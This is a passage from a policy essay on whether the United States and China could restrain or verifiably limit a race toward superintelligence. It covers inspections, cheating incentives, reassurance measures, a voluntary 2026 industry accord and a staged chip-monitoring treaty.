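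A real bid for superintelligence would probably need far more compute than that, and a government could not easily hide the data centers. But it would not need to hide them, because companies build the same data centers to serve customers. A rival can count chips and power stations to estimate the most that a project could do, but it cannot tell what the project is actually doing. Restraint is hardest to sustain in the repeated game when, as here, the chance of noticing a breach (*q*) is low and the temptation to commit one (*T*) is very large.

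Inspectors could see much more, but that access could expose confidential information. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then used its right to redact METR's report to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could speed up other developers. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and secrecy in arms control. An American company that will not let an American nonprofit publish such evidence would probably not show it to Chinese inspectors.

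Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work permanently inside every leading AI company, much as supervisors work inside some banks, and he has committed Anthropic to this. It is a promising way to check companies within one country, because the evaluators can keep a company's secrets and report only whether it is keeping its promises. If rival states used this approach, each would have to trust an evaluator that the other had let in, and would still worry about undeclared laboratories.

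### What an early cheater would gain

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. With gaps that short, a government that discovered a secret project might still have time to respond.

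The danger is that a small lead could grow. Suppose each generation of models helps build the next in half the time, and the first takes six months. A country with a six-month head start would finish its fourth generation before its rival finished its first. Amodei says this kind of feedback has begun, though nobody knows whether it will keep compounding or slow down for lack of chips, electricity and experimental data.

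Mazarr expects many small steps instead of a sudden leap. He also argues that scientific discoveries need testing and new weapons need factories. If he is right, a cheater would gain an advantage, but other states could still retaliate, as tacit restraint requires. His argument about factories is stronger than his argument about small steps, because the acceleration Amodei describes is happening in software, where steps can follow one another very quickly.

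A decisive advantage would also have to protect its owner from a nuclear response. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider it far from clear that AI could do this, and cite another study's assessment that it is unlikely. But a president who believed superintelligence would neutralize a rival's missiles would have the same motive to cheat even if that belief were false.

This is why some writers think tacit restraint cannot last when the prize is so large. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with verification because they think the two sides trust each other too little for anything less. Older cases support them. The nuclear test halt of 1958 collapsed even though much less was to be gained by breaking it, and the restraints that lasted mostly ruled out acts neither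 side badly wanted to commit.

### Showing that a winner would not dominate

If neither country will stop building superintelligence, the leader could still try to convince its rival that it would not abuse its position. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other states' survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. A country could practice restraint and still build superintelligence, so restraint would be a substitute for an agreement to forgo a bid. It is meant to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely.

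A state's promise to forgo a bid for superintelligence is hard to believe for two reasons. The consequences of breaking it may seem serious today but trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Governments also change, and the temptation of dominance may change the people in them, so even a sincere promise today is weak evidence that later leaders would keep it.

Many ordinary signals fail for these reasons. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominating its rival. It would spend 30 on reassuring gestures now if they prevented an attack that would stop it from dominating later. Once it had spent the 30, it would have just as much reason to dominate. A public promise does somewhat better, because breaking it damages the country's reputation, but a loss of 10 in reputation will not outweigh a gain of 100. A deposit of 120 that the government would forfeit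 if it attacked could work, at least in theory.

Patell and Guest describe a range of measures that the United States could combine:

- Diplomats could keep repeating assurances and emphasize benefits that both countries would share, such as curing diseases. Private assurances cost nothing, so they are weak evidence on their own.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. But anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo such training, and a rival could not be sure that no secret model existed.
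- Congress could tighten its control over first strikes and covert action. One bill defined a significant conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, which a fast, automated attack might not meet.
- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its word.
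- Engineers could design weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. This would need technology that does not exist yet.

They admit that the most effective measures are far outside normal policy and that the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. Some could also backfire, since new rules for AI weapons might suggest that such weapons are coming.

They also argue, more hopefully, that a rival does not need complete reassurance. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 30% chance that Washington would use it to destroy China's independence. The combined risk is 6%. If China would attack only when the risk exceeded 5%, measures that lowered the last figure to 20% would bring the total to 4% and prevent a war. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound as long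 as the threat remains uncertain. The reasoning becomes much weaker as the United States gets closer to superintelligence, when reassurance would matter most.

Mazarr combines promises like these with resilience, in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that countries could create something similar by making their AI industries and infrastructure hard to cripple. The United States would also restrain its use of new AI capabilities and work with China against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. This strategy is easier to start than a treaty and less provocative than threats of sabotage. But Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. If China did the same, both countries would be safer from attack while still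 moving toward superintelligence at full speed. The strategy would do little to reduce the risk that one of them loses control of a superintelligence.

### Can governments hold their companies to a limit?

Companies are building the most advanced American models, but a rival state may not distinguish those companies from the American government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. Beijing would probably hold Washington responsible if an American company broke an understanding between the two governments.

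So far, Washington has mostly relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

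Amodei says that some forms of coordination between competing AI companies are legally difficult and need government support. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then wants governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He later set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. A leading company may be sincere about safety and still benefit if everyone slows down.

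China could make the same objection to the United States. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let America keep its lead, which may help him persuade Washington but gives China a reason to refuse. The United States accepted a permanent halt to nuclear testing partly because it had already carried out more tests than any other country, and China would view a limit that froze the current AI ranking similarly.

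### A verified treaty

The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would address several of these problems. The United States and China would lead an executive council, consolidate AI chips in monitored facilities and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. They would sanction countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project. Enforcement could still involve something like the sabotage in MAIM, but under agreed rules and with better information.

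Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such a treaty the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, industry would lose money, and governments could abuse some of the powers they gained. They also acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist. Better algorithms could make it less effective the longer governments wait.

They propose building up to the full treaty in stages. Governments could begin locating chips before agreeing on any limit, which would help each judge whether the other's declarations were accurate. Neither would have to slow down, so this would show little about whether either was willing to forgo superintelligence. But it would reduce one of the greatest obstacles to a limit, which is that neither government can currently tell whether the other is complying.
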